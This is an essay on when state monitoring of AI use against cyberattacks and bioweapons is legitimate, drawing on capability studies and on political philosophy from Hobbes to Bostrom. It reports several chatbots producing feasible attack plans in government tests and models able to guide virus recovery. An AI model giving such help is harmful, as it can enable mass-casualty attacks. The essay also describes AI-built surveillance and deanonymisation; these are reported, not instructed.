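# State monitoring of AI use to prevent cyberattacks and bioweapons: when is it legitimate?

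## What is monitored, what it is meant to prevent, and what legitimacy means

State monitoring of AI use is the collection or inspection of information about how people use artificial intelligence, by a government or by a company that a government requires to do it. Its usual declared purpose is to stop individuals and small groups from using AI to break into computer systems or make biological weapons. Governments have long watched for dangerous conduct, for example by tapping telephones and licensing the sale of explosives. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may give many more people skills that once took years of training, which strengthens the case for monitoring. They can also read and sort the messages that human analysts used to read, which removes the labour cost that once limited how many people a state could watch.

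### Dangerous skills in more hands

AI models' hacking skill is growing fast. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures this skill by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks a model can finish alone. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, that time doubled about every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026, and two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded that trend. Mythos Preview also completed both of the institute's simulated attacks on a company network, succeeding in six of ten attempts at one and three of ten at the other. The networks were small and undefended, and the model started with some access to them, so the result does not directly apply to well-defended networks such as a bank's.

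A separate question is how much a model adds to what an unskilled person can do, which researchers call uplift. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) set 157 people a series of hacking challenges and gave half the participants AI tools. Most of the differences between the groups were too small to rule out chance, and nearly everyone failed the harder challenges with or without AI. On the easiest challenge, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical training.

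Reports from the field are more alarming. Anthropic writes in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored hackers and lone operators. In one case, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 corporate cloud customers, in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. Anthropic chose the most notable cases it had found. It describes these thieves as advanced, so this case is better evidence of what AI does for experienced criminals than of what it does for beginners.

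The gap between knowing and doing is wider in biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory to work through tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, against 6.6% of those with only the internet. Chance could easily explain this difference, although the AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts and traced part of this failure to bad advice. In one key task, only 29 of the 77 people with AI tried a combination of materials and method that could have worked, and 12 succeeded. Models released in 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes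 identified in the analysis.

AI already helps novices substantially with biology work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) infers from such results that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. It also reports that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from commercially bought DNA. All three trials with human participants used models from 2025, which newer models have since surpassed, so their weaker findings offer little reassurance about current models.

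The danger extends beyond hacking and biology. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini in spring 2026. All four produced feasible information for planning and carrying out an attack, according to GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026).

### Surveillance without the labour cost

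Until recently, a state that wanted to know what people were saying had to pay people to listen and write reports. That expense protected many people who had no legal protection. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems that authorities use in six countries, including number-plate readers in the United States and a policing platform in China. It describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of sustaining surveillance at scale.

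Some recent cases suggest how large that fall is. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) summarises the surveillance cases that Anthropic found among its users. In Mali, a single consultant to the security authorities used Claude to build a system that draws data from the country's mobile operators and compiles dossiers on people. In China, one religious affairs intelligence office now produces thousands of investigations a month, work that used to take "many teams of analysts". Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI was making such work cheaper and more efficient but had not fundamentally changed whom governments target.

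Pseudonyms also protect people less than they used to. Identifying the person behind one once took slow manual work, but *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) presents experiments in which language models do it at scale. A government with such tools no longer has to decide in advance whom to watch, because it can collect data on everyone and choose later. It could use the same method to find a would-be poisoner or a journalist's source among millions of accounts.

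### Where a state can watch

A person who tries to misuse AI leaves traces in several places, and a government can learn quite different things from each.

**Chips and data centres.** Companies train and run the most capable models on large numbers of specialised chips. An inspector who tracks the sale and rental of this computing power can learn who has a lot of it and roughly how heavily they use it, but not what anyone typed. This helps against a group trying to build or run its own powerful model, but not against a person who asks an existing chatbot for help.

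**Developers.** A government can examine AI developers' test results, safeguards, and records of accidents and misuse. AISI's tests are one example. Because this information is about the product, examining it intrudes little on users' privacy, but it will not identify a particular person planning an attack.

**User accounts and conversations.** A chatbot's logs can contain the draft of an attack, but they also contain medical worries, legal troubles and things that people have told nobody else. AI companies already run automated checks on this material for their own purposes. Users can avoid these checks with the "open-weight" models that some developers publish, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run where no company sees the conversation. In July 2026 AISI reported that two leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four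 to seven months before them, a shorter lag than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. If that lag holds, monitoring accounts at the leading companies delays unmonitored access to the same skill by some months. Governments can also avoid company checks this way. Axios reports that Mali ended up running its surveillance platform locally on other models.

**Physical supplies.** Making a biological weapon requires materials. Synthetic DNA is among the most useful, and specialist firms make it to order. A firm can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens. A government can also require know-your-customer checks, in which the seller verifies who the buyer is and sometimes reports the sale. These checks work whichever AI model gave the advice, and they affect a small group of buyers, mostly laboratories. They also apply at the physical stage, where the novices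 in the trial by Hong and colleagues mostly failed. They have no real counterpart for cyberattacks, because an attacker with a laptop and an internet connection needs to buy little else.

**General communications.** Intelligence agencies have intercepted telephone calls, e-mails and web traffic for decades. This is the broadest of the five points and the least specific to AI. It covers people who have never used a chatbot, and it may detect conspiracies that didn't involve one.

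### Who looks, and at whom

Whether monitoring by a company counts as state monitoring depends on why the company looks. If a statute orders an AI company to scan its users' conversations, that is state monitoring, even though the company's software does the scanning. In delegated monitoring, a private company looks for its own reasons, such as enforcing its terms of use, and then passes what it finds to the state, either by choice or because the law requires it to report.

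In the United States, companies can largely choose whether to pass on what they find. CybersecAsia described a case in 2026 in which OpenAI banned accounts after exchanges that experts later judged potentially usable for mass-casualty attacks. The company did not tell the police, and no federal statute required it to. The distinction between company and state monitoring also matters legally, because the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government and those who act for it, but not by a company acting on its own initiative. Delegated monitoring can therefore give the police information that they would otherwise have needed a warrant to get. This distinction weakens as officials put more pressure on a company to search.

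Monitoring also differs in whom it covers. Targeted monitoring covers a person already under suspicion on stated grounds, as when detectives read a man's messages because a witness saw him testing a bomb. Bulk monitoring covers many people without prior suspicion, in order to find the few who are dangerous. An AI company that scans every conversation and refers a handful to the police is doing both delegated and bulk monitoring. Bulk monitoring often leads to targeted monitoring, when a scan flags an account and an investigator opens it. People disagree about where in that sequence the intrusion begins. Some hold that an automated scan harms nobody until a person reads the message. Others answer that people will write differently if they know every message is scanned, and that a change of policy could allow investigators to read stored messages.

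### Legitimate, legal and effective

A power is legitimate when people have good reason to accept it. Legitimacy differs from popularity, since people may tolerate a power out of fear or because they don't know about it. One reason to accept state monitoring is that protecting people from violence is among the oldest duties of a state. Whether that reason is good enough depends on what the state does with the power and whether anyone can stop it.

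A power can be legal without being legitimate. If a legislature authorises officials to read everyone's letters in secret, the reading is lawful, but the people whose letters they open may still have good reason to object. An effective power can also be illegitimate. The Chinese office, with its thousands of investigations a month, is very productive by its own measure, but that gives the believers in its files no reason to accept it. A power that does not work is hard to call legitimate, though, because monitoring that never finds an attacker takes away people's privacy without making them safer.

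Courts and human-rights bodies have a fairly standard test for surveillance, and it is the best available guide to what counts as a good reason. The test requires a basis in law, a legitimate aim, necessity, proportionality, oversight and a remedy. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, for instance, allows a public authority to interfere with private life only when this is in accordance with the law and necessary in a democratic society for aims such as national security or the prevention of crime.

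Suppose someone keeps stealing from the lockers at a town's swimming pool, and the council wants to install a camera. It needs a published rule that permits cameras (a basis in law), and its purpose must be to stop theft, not to monitor staff breaks (a legitimate aim). If better locks would end the thefts, it should buy those instead (necessity). A camera pointed at the lockers may be justified, but one in the changing cubicles would invade privacy too much, however many thieves it caught (proportionality). Somebody outside the pool's management should check who views the recordings (oversight), and a swimmer whom the staff wrongly accuse must be able to complain and have the record cleared (a remedy).

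Proportionality in its full sense, which includes necessity, requires an intrusion to be suited to its aim, no greater than needed, and beneficial enough to justify the burden on those affected. The aim of preventing cyberattacks and bioweapons is seldom disputed, and most of the argument is about these three requirements. The third can mislead when the feared harm is enormous, because almost any intrusion seems justified when compared with an epidemic. Much therefore depends on whether the monitoring would help prevent the epidemic and whether a less intrusive measure would work as well.

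Oversight needs the same hard look. Sania and colleagues use the term "symbolic safeguards" for procedures of accountability that nobody seriously enforces, and they found the features that enable authoritarian practices in systems from democracies as well as autocracies. A review board that exists on paper therefore proves little. Five questions get closer to how a monitoring power works in practice:

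- What does the monitor watch, and how much does that disclose about people who have done nothing wrong?
- Who does the watching: a government agency, a company under orders, or a company acting for itself?
- What leads from the mass of data to a look at a named person?
- Who authorises that look, who reviews it afterwards, and do they answer to the agency that wanted it?
- What evidence is there that the monitoring works, in attacks prevented and not only in accounts flagged?

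## Hobbes, Locke and later liberals on protection and the danger of the protector

Political philosophers have disagreed since the seventeenth century about how much power people should give a state to protect them from one another. The English philosophers Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) and John Locke (1632–1704) framed the disagreement. Hobbes feared that a weak government would fail to stop private violence, while Locke feared a government so powerful that nobody could stop it. Later liberals developed Locke's fear in several ways, and some also tried to answer Hobbes's. Each position implies conditions that state monitoring of AI use would have to meet.

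### Hobbes's case for a strong state

Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, after a decade of civil war in the British Isles. His argument has six steps:

1. Anyone can kill anyone. Chapter 13, *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, observes that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by secret plotting or by joining with others.
2. Where no common power keeps people in check, even peaceful people have reason to strike first, because they cannot tell who means them harm. Hobbes calls this condition war even when nobody is fighting, since nobody has any assurance of peace.
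3. Promises do not end the war, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". People need a power large enough to enforce them. Chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, measures how large "by comparison with the enemy we fear".
4. Each person therefore has reason to give up the right of self-government to one ruler or assembly, the sovereign, provided that everyone else does the same. All of them then count as authors of whatever the sovereign does for their peace and safety.
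5. The sovereign's duty is the safety of the people, which for Hobbes includes a contented life as well as survival. The sovereign chooses the means, and according to chapter 30, *Of the Office of the Sovereign Representative*, answers for that choice only to God.
6. Subjects owe obedience only while they receive protection. "The end of obedience is protection", writes Hobbes, in *Leviathan*, chapter 21, and a subject whom the state can no longer protect may look for safety elsewhere.

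If all six steps hold, subjects have good reason to accept whatever the sovereign judges necessary to protect them, for as long as the protection lasts.

Hobbes also offers a possible answer to the complaint that bulk monitoring treats everyone as a suspect. He notes in chapter 13 that people lock their doors against fellow citizens and their chests against their own children and servants, even though laws and officers already protect them. These precautions imply that someone may be dishonest without accusing anyone in particular, and a state that scans everyone's messages could say the same of its scan. But the comparison understates the intrusion, because a scan exposes honest people's private messages, while a locked chest does no harm to an honest servant.

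### One attacker with the strength of an army

The first step of Hobbes's argument is that people are roughly equal in their ability to kill each other. One man with a knife could kill a king, but ruining a city took an army, and armies are hard to hide. If AI let one person shut down a country's hospitals, or make and release an epidemic virus, Hobbes's reasoning implies that the state would need more power, because he thinks the power people need depends on the enemy they face.

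The state would also have to keep order differently. Hobbes's sovereign relies on fear of punishment, which deters people who expect to be caught and care about the consequences. It does little to deter an attacker who hides behind a chain of hijacked computers or who wants to die, and punishing someone after a virus has begun to spread doesn't stop it. The state would have to discover the attack while the attacker was still preparing it, which requires some kind of monitoring. For Hobbes, the duty to obey ends when protection does, so a government that left its people open to such attacks would also be losing its claim to their obedience. The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this reasoning to its limit in a proposal for universal surveillance against technologies that could destroy civilisation.

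All of this depends on the supposition about AI. So far AI has clearly helped skilled hackers, but the novices in the laboratory trial, who used older models, gained little. On this evidence, the enemy is more dangerous than before but not yet as dangerous as an army. By Hobbes's measure, the state may therefore need to monitor more than it used to, but there is no evidence yet that it needs to monitor everything.

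Even an army-sized threat would not entitle the state to unlimited support from its subjects. In chapter 21, Hobbes says each subject keeps a right of self-preservation that no agreement can transfer. A subject may resist people who come to kill him, even if the sovereign has justly condemned him, and need not confess to a crime without a promise of pardon. This protects less than a modern right to silence or privacy, because it lets the subject refuse to cooperate but places no duty on the sovereign. A Hobbesian subject could refuse to unlock his own chat history, and the state could break the lock, without either wronging the other. The right also covers only the subject's defence of himself. Hobbes denies anyone the liberty to resist the state "in defence of another man, guilty or innocent", so an AI company could not invoke the right to withhold a customer's conversations.

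Chapter 30 of Leviathan places more limits on the sovereign. Hobbes says that a good law is necessary for the good of the people and that the lawmaker must make the reasons for it plain. He dismisses unnecessary laws as "traps for money". He also expects the sovereign to look after people's safety through public instruction and general laws, rather than through "care applied to individuals", except to protect them from injuries when they complain. A secret programme that watched everyone and stopped no attacks would fail all these standards, but Hobbes gives nobody the right to enforce them against the sovereign.

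Hobbes's example of ostracism shows how much harm that omission can do. The citizens of Athens could banish a man for ten years by writing his name on shells, and they considered not "what crime he had done, but what hurt he would do". They banished Aristides for his reputation for justice, and Hyperbolus, a "scurrilous jester", as a joke. Hobbes tells both stories and still holds that the Athenians had the right to banish these men. In present-day terms, he accepts preventive punishment without appeal, even though he knows it produces false positives.

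### Sorell's emergency powers and Hammond's forecast

Tom Sorell, a philosopher at the University of Warwick, keeps Hobbes's concern for security but rejects his unlimited sovereign. In *Emergencies in Sober Hobbesianism*, he argues that Hobbes exaggerated how easily disagreement turns into war, how readily violence breaks out in a settled society, and how hard people find it to see past their own interests. Once these exaggerations are corrected, several bodies can share in judging what security requires. The state's purpose is then to let people lead their own lives, with the protection of life as an overriding limit.

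Sorell then turns Hobbes's idea of a good law into a test for emergency powers. An extraordinary measure must address a threat that ordinary measures do not, and it must reduce deaths and injuries. It must also keep a connection with normal justice. It helps if the measure has an expiry date, if people versed in ordinary legal standards must authorise each use, and if the legislature debates it in normal times, with a fair hearing for both security experts and defenders of human rights.

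He accepts surveillance, even in secret, as long as it is not "indiscriminate and omnipresent". If a bug in a terrorist's bedroom picks up the plan for an attack, he thinks the security services may act on it, because life "hugely outweighs" privacy when the two conflict. But he thinks the USA Patriot Act, which Congress passed soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, goes too far. It made it much easier for the government to access internet providers' databases, without having to show that the people in them had committed or would commit a crime. He argues that powers this sweeping are so hard to prove necessary that they fail even Hobbes's standard. An AI company's store of conversations is a database of this kind, and more revealing than most.

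Sorell's test fits AI less well in one respect. An emergency power should end with the emergency, but the knowledge needed to build a model that can help with pathogens will not go away. A legislature can still set an expiry date and make officials argue for renewal, though renewals can become routine.

In his essay series *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond compares AI to cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes. People could give up on privacy, defend themselves with lead underwear and thicker walls, or ban the glasses and build an "x-ray Leviathan" to inspect everyone's glasses. They could not just agree to leave the glasses alone, because each person would do better by wearing them whatever the others did. Restating Hobbes in economists' terms, Hammond argues that the more technology empowers individuals, the more harm they can do to one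 another, and that where this harm is great, there tends to be either civil conflict or harsh enforcement. He sees liberal democracy as on a "knife edge" between the collapse of the state and an AI-run surveillance state.

This is a forecast of what societies will do under pressure, and people may have good reason to reject the outcome it predicts. Hammond thinks the United States overreacted to the attacks of 2001. He cites an estimate that fear of flying caused 1,600 extra road deaths in the following year, and he notes that the security measures outlasted the fear and that officials used some of them against domestic threats. He would prefer to speed up defensive technology, which would weaken the case for inspectors. He also expects constitutional limits on government to push the most extreme monitoring into private companies. If he is right, rules that bind only the state will miss much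 of the monitoring.

Hammond also cites the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who studied the US federal government between 1817 and 1905 and found that it grew faster once railways and telegraphs let politicians monitor distant officials. Hammond takes this as a sign that easier monitoring changes the size of the state. The finding also shows that the state can monitor its own agents, which matters for Locke's objection.

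### Locke's foxes and lions

Locke agreed with Hobbes that life without government is unsafe. People in that condition judge their own quarrels with bias, so they set up a government to have an impartial judge to whom anyone can appeal. But an absolute ruler still judges his own quarrels with his subjects, so he and they remain as they would be without government. In section 93 of the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), Locke mocks the idea that people would take care to avoid "pole-cats, or foxes" and then "think it safety, to be devoured by lions".

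Locke argues that people under a ruler with arbitrary power are worse off than they were without a government, because they have given up their means of defence. In section 137 he compares a man exposed to the arbitrary power of 100,000 separate individuals with a man exposed to one person who commands 100,000. The second man is in more danger, because nobody can be sure that the commander's will is any better than other people's, and his force is 100,000 times greater. Locke concludes that a government must rule by published, standing laws and through "known authorized judges".

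A follower of Hobbes could object that Locke assumes each of the 100,000 individuals has only one man's strength. If AI gave a few of them the strength of thousands, the danger from individuals would be much closer to the danger from a ruler. Turner (2020), in *Conceptualising a protection of liberal constitutionalism post 9/11*, argues similarly that terrorism may now endanger freedom more than the state does. He cites a rise in terrorist incidents in Europe from 253 in 2016 to 282 in 2017. Such counts cannot show which danger is greater, since European governments may do comparatively little harm because courts and constitutions restrain them.

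Hobbes would also object to the outside judge because, in his view, whoever can overrule the sovereign is the real sovereign, and someone must then watch that person too. He blames the habit of "controlling those controllers" for much of the bloodshed of his time. But constitutional states have since divided power between courts, legislatures and executives for centuries, and many have stayed peaceful, which counts against him.

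Hobbes's remaining defence, in chapter 30 of *Leviathan*, is that a ruler gains nothing by weakening his own people, since a weak people makes a weak sovereign. Locke replies that a ruler can protect people from each other and still use them badly, just as any owner of animals stops them from injuring one another because he profits from their work.

Locke's argument allows the state to act against dangerous people, but it is concerned with who decides, and so supports independent authorisation of searches. It also limits each power to the purpose for which it was created. Locke observes that a general may hang a soldier for deserting his post but may not take "one farthing" of the soldier's property, because the safety of the army does not require it. Function creep breaks this principle, for example when officials with the power to search conversations for pathogen designs also search them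 for unpaid taxes.

Locke also denies that a legislature may hand its lawmaking to anyone else. This is a problem for delegated monitoring if a company alone sets the threshold for giving a user's name to the police, because the public then lives under a rule made by a body it did not choose.

### Mill on buying poison

John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century English liberal, argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that only actual or probable harm to others could justify society in restraining someone. Making a bioweapon plainly meets that condition. It is harder to say what the state may do earlier, when a person has only acquired some means of doing harm. Mill accepted that governments may prevent crimes as well as punish them, and that anyone who sees a person "evidently preparing" a crime may step in. But he considered prevention far easier to abuse than punishment, because almost any legitimate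 activity makes some crime easier. Examples include learning chemistry and asking a chatbot how a virus enters a cell.

Mill discusses this problem using the example of poisons. If they had no use except murder, the state could ban them. Because they also have legitimate uses, he rejects even a rule that every buyer must bring a doctor's certificate, which would always make poisons more expensive and sometimes make them impossible to get. He would instead require the seller to record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the exact quality and quantity sold, and the buyer's stated purpose. The law might also require a witness when there is no prescription. These rules would make a poisoner easier to trace while placing little burden on honest buyers.

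Know-your-customer checks on synthetic DNA resemble Mill's register. A government scan of chatbot conversations does not, because it covers everything a person asks the chatbot, while the register records only the purchase of one dangerous thing. Mill would also allow a special restriction on a man already convicted of violence while drunk. Like targeted monitoring, that restriction singles someone out because of his own past conduct.

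A Hobbesian would answer that a register helps the police only after the victim is dead. That may be enough for arsenic, where one trial deters the next poisoner, but with a pathogen the first crime could be the catastrophe. This justifies going beyond Mill for the few most dangerous sequences, which a seller should check before shipping them. It is a weaker argument for reading everyone's conversations, since Mill already lets the police act against a person who shows clear signs of preparing an attack. He does not explain how the police should find those signs if nobody may look until the signs exist. Sometimes a relative or colleague reports them, and sometimes a company notices them while running its own service.

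### Fear, and power that nobody uses

The political theorist Judith Shklar based her liberalism of fear on the worst that can happen to people rather than the best life they could lead. Douglass (2023) explains in *Cruelty, Injustice, and the Liberalism of Fear* that its central idea is "putting cruelty first" among the evils to avoid. Because governments can be cruel on a scale that few private people can match, Shklar values rights as "the politically indispensable dispersion of power". In her reading of Montesquieu, the laws should let people feel free because the government "does not, indeed cannot, terrorize us".

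The word "cannot" sets a demanding standard for monitoring. A promise that officials will read only the messages of dangerous people does not meet it if one office could decide tomorrow to read the rest. Shklar's approach also focuses on the people least able to fight back. A foreign student on a temporary visa may be afraid to ask a chatbot about a protest, even if a lawyer would ask the same question without hesitation.

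Hobbes could reply that private people terrorise one another too. He counts "continual fear" among the worst features of life without government. The UnPopulist's *If Eliminating Fear of the State Is a Liberal Country's First Job* says that Shklar's measure of a liberal society covers cruelty between citizens as well as by the state. Someone who hates cruelty therefore has reason to want poisoners caught. This reply shows that Shklar needs a state able to investigate. It does not justify Hobbes's method of keeping everyone in awe of a single power, since that would replace one fear with another.

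Republican theorists, named after the Roman republic and not the US party, go further. Philip Pettit and Quentin Skinner have revived the idea that a person is unfree whenever someone else holds unchecked power over them, whether or not that power is used. Pettit calls this domination. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. The slave may go years without being beaten or given an order, but the master could do either at any time. In 2013, after Edward Snowden disclosed the scale of US surveillance, Skinner applied the idea to e-mail. He argued that people lose liberty because someone has the power to read their messages, even if nobody does. On this view, people lose freedom as soon as officials can open an archive of their AI conversations at will.

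Hobbes knew an earlier form of this argument and thought it confused. He defined liberty as the absence of external obstacles, and by that definition an unread file does not reduce anyone's liberty. He remarked that the city of Lucca had the word LIBERTAS written on its turrets, but no one could infer from this that its citizens had more liberty than people in Constantinople. A better answer on his side is that any state strong enough to protect people is also strong enough to hurt them, so if that capacity alone made a state dominating, no free state could exist.

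Republicans reply that power dominates people only when they have no control over it. If an outside judge must approve each search, and the person searched can later challenge it, officials can no longer search at their own discretion. By the same reasoning, a company that can read any customer's conversations whenever it likes dominates its customers, so moving the monitoring from government to business would not solve the problem. Someone with a usable bioweapon also has unchecked power over many people, so republicans have as much reason as Hobbes to want a state that can stop that person.

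### Order first, but not by any means whatever

The English philosopher Bernard Williams tried to take account of both Hobbes and Shklar, and he adopted Shklar's understanding of liberalism. In *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, a collection of essays published in 2005, after his death, he called how to secure order, protection, safety and trust the first political question. It comes first because a society needs some answer to it before it can take up other questions, and it needs an answer all the time. But a regime that keeps order by terrorising its subjects has become part of the problem and has not solved it. Williams concluded that a state must be able to justify its power to each person subject to it, and that people's acceptance of the justification does not count if the state's coercion produced it.

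This means that state monitoring deserves serious consideration, since preventing mass killing is part of the first question. It also means that the state must be able to justify the monitoring to everyone affected, including the student whose account a scan wrongly flagged. Officials may keep particular methods secret, but they cannot justify a programme to people who do not know it exists. Even Hobbes thought that a lawmaker should declare the reasons for a law.

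Williams's condition about coerced acceptance helps us judge when an opinion poll is evidence of legitimacy. Sorell cites a 2008 survey of 27,000 people in the European Union, in which 75% were content to have all their internet use monitored in the fight against terrorism. He suggests that laws permitting such intrusion may be legitimate if people really do rank security above privacy, though he acknowledges that people who worry about privacy may be hard for pollsters to reach. Under Williams's condition, the poll is some evidence of legitimacy where people know what the state does and can safely object, but the same figure would not be evidence in a country that punishes objectors.

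A Hobbesian could accept most of this and point out that somebody still has to decide whether the justification is good enough. Williams leaves that decision largely to the politics of each time and place. His test rules out terror and deceit, but it gives little help in choosing between a democracy that requires a warrant for every search and one that scans every conversation, if both justify their policies to their citizens.

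### Who gains and who pays

In "Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance" (2003), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron criticised politicians' frequent claim after an attack that the country must find a new balance between liberty and security. He argued that measures against terrorism in practice mostly reduce the liberty of a minority for the sake of the majority's safety, rather than trading everyone's liberty for everyone's safety as the image suggests. Reducing liberty increases the power of the state, and people need security against the state as well. A loss of liberty also does not prove that anyone has become safer. Governments should produce evidence that a measure works, because some measures mainly satisfy the public's wish to see something done.

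Suppose ten million people use a chatbot and a scan flags one in every 10,000 of them. The police receive 1,000 names, perhaps five of them belonging to dangerous people. All ten million users become slightly safer, but police officers read the conversations of 995 innocent people. Each user might accept a small risk of being wrongly flagged in return for the protection if errors fell at random, but they would cluster on microbiologists, security researchers, and anyone whose language or politics the system handles badly. Many of the same people would be flagged again the next year. According to Turner, the philosopher David Luban holds that people find it easy to embrace security when the rights at stake are not their own.

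Sarah Thomas, writing for the Cato Institute's Libertarianism.org, doubts that freedom and security always trade off. Keeping people's private information in a database makes them less secure against any malicious person who gains access to it. A central archive of everyone's AI conversations would be an obvious target for the hackers that the monitoring is supposed to catch.

Richard Posner, a US appeals court judge whose views Turner sets out, takes the opposing view. He argues that because terrorist attacks can be so destructive, policy should shift from punishing them to preventing them. He adds that judges know little about security, so they should review the government's actions with "a light judicial hand". He limits this argument to terrorism that could create a national emergency. The case for prevention is even stronger for an engineered epidemic, but the case for light review is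 less persuasive because it would weaken outside oversight exactly when the government claims the greatest danger and the public is least able to verify it.

Hobbes gives Waldron some support. In chapter 30 of *Leviathan*, he argues that everyone owes an equal debt for their defence, because life is equally dear to rich and poor, and that the sovereign must do equal justice to both. A Hobbesian can fairly tell the 995 that they too are alive because there was no epidemic. But if the debt is equal, people who were not suspected should help bear the burden on those who were.

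### Restraining people who have done no wrong

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick gives the example of a person with epilepsy whom others forbid to drive. That person has done nothing wrong and might never cause a crash. Because the ban makes everyone else safer but disadvantages that person, Nozick holds that the others owe them compensation for the disadvantage, such as the extra cost of taxis.

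Nozick limits prohibition more strictly when the danger depends on somebody's choice. Others may not forbid an act that is harmless unless the person later decides to do wrong, except when the person already intends the act as a step towards that wrong. He is more tentative about detaining people because others predict that they will commit crimes. If the public may do this at all, it must compensate them for the disadvantages it imposes, and if it is unwilling to do so, it must leave them free.

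Sorell's example of a man who likes to stroll through the city at night and has caught a dangerous virus illustrates the distinction. The man can infect people without deciding to harm anyone, so the state may quarantine him, and by Nozick's principle it should compensate him. When a graduate student asks a chatbot how a pathogen spreads through the air, no harm follows unless the student decides to cause it, so the state may not treat the question as an offence. But a man who asks the same question after writing a plan to release the pathogen on a train is taking a step towards murder, and the police may stop him.

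Someone has to know about the plan to tell the student from the murderer, and Nozick's rule about restraint does not settle who may look for it. His principle of compensation does help settle what the state owes people after it has looked. Everyone is subject to a general scan and shares whatever safety it brings, so the people it leaves worse off than the rest are those it wrongly singles out. They may lose an account or a job offer, or spend a night in a police cell. A state that followed Nozick would owe them a quick review, a cleared record and payment for their losses. Money can't undo an armed raid on a family's home, but a duty to pay for each false positive would give officials a reason to refer fewer innocent people.

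A Hobbesian can reply that when one further decision might kill millions, waiting for proof of a plan risks everyone's life. This argument is strong where the danger is vast and the restraint is light, as when a seller holds a DNA order for a week to check the buyer. It is much weaker for heavy restraints such as detention, because would-be mass killers are so rare that nearly everyone detained on a prediction would be harmless, as Aristides was when Athens banished him.

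### Conditions for monitoring

All these writers can agree that a monitoring programme needs evidence that it works, since even Hobbes would reject monitoring that protects nobody. They disagree most about bulk monitoring. Hobbes would accept it on the sovereign's judgement, Sorell would reject it if it were indiscriminate, and Locke's argument leaves room for it under published law and an outside judge. Hobbes would also rely on the ruler's conscience to enforce the conditions. Governments have long obeyed courts without collapsing, which is good reason to reject that part of his view and let independent bodies enforce them.

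| Position | Monitoring it could accept | Conditions it would set |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | Whatever the sovereign judges necessary, including bulk monitoring | It protects people in fact, the state declares its reasons, and the law treats rich and poor alike |
| Sorell | Surveillance on stated grounds, in secret if necessary | Ordinary powers cannot meet the threat, people versed in normal law authorise its use, and the power has a route back to normal |
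| Hammond | Limited oversight of the most capable AI | Defensive technology advances fast enough to reduce the need for inspection |
| Locke | Monitoring under published, standing law | A judge outside the agency decides, officials use the findings for no other purpose, and the legislature sets the rules for companies |
| Mill | Registers of dangerous purchases, and action against people evidently preparing a crime | Honest users can still get what they need without much difficulty |
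| Shklar | Investigation by bodies that can block one another | No single office can use it to terrorise people, including those least able to resist |
| Pettit and Skinner | Searches that the public controls through law | No official or company can look at will, and the person searched can challenge the search |
| Williams | Monitoring that helps to secure order without terror | The state can justify it to each person it affects, and their acceptance is free |
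| Waldron | Measures with a proven gain in safety | The government shows who loses liberty, who gains safety, and how much power the state acquires |
| Nozick | Restraint of people who are carrying out a plan to do harm | The public compensates innocent people whom it restrains |

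## Bostrom's proposal of universal surveillance against civilisation-destroying technology

Hobbes held that the power people need depends on the enemy they face. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considers an enemy who could be anyone, a single person with a technology that can wreck civilisation. He describes a surveillance system that would record everyone on Earth nearly all the time to stop such a person. Bulk monitoring could hardly cover more people or more of their lives, so the proposal is a good test of the argument for milder kinds.

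### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom puts down to luck rather than careful policy. Humanity can't put a ball back, because it can't un-invent a technology.

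Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which physicists found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have the weapon. In Bostrom's scenario, a government could close every physics department, but the secret would leak or scientists abroad would rediscover it. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Many people would each eventually destroy a city, some out of hatred, some for ransom and some just to see what would happen.

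Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More fully, it is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity.

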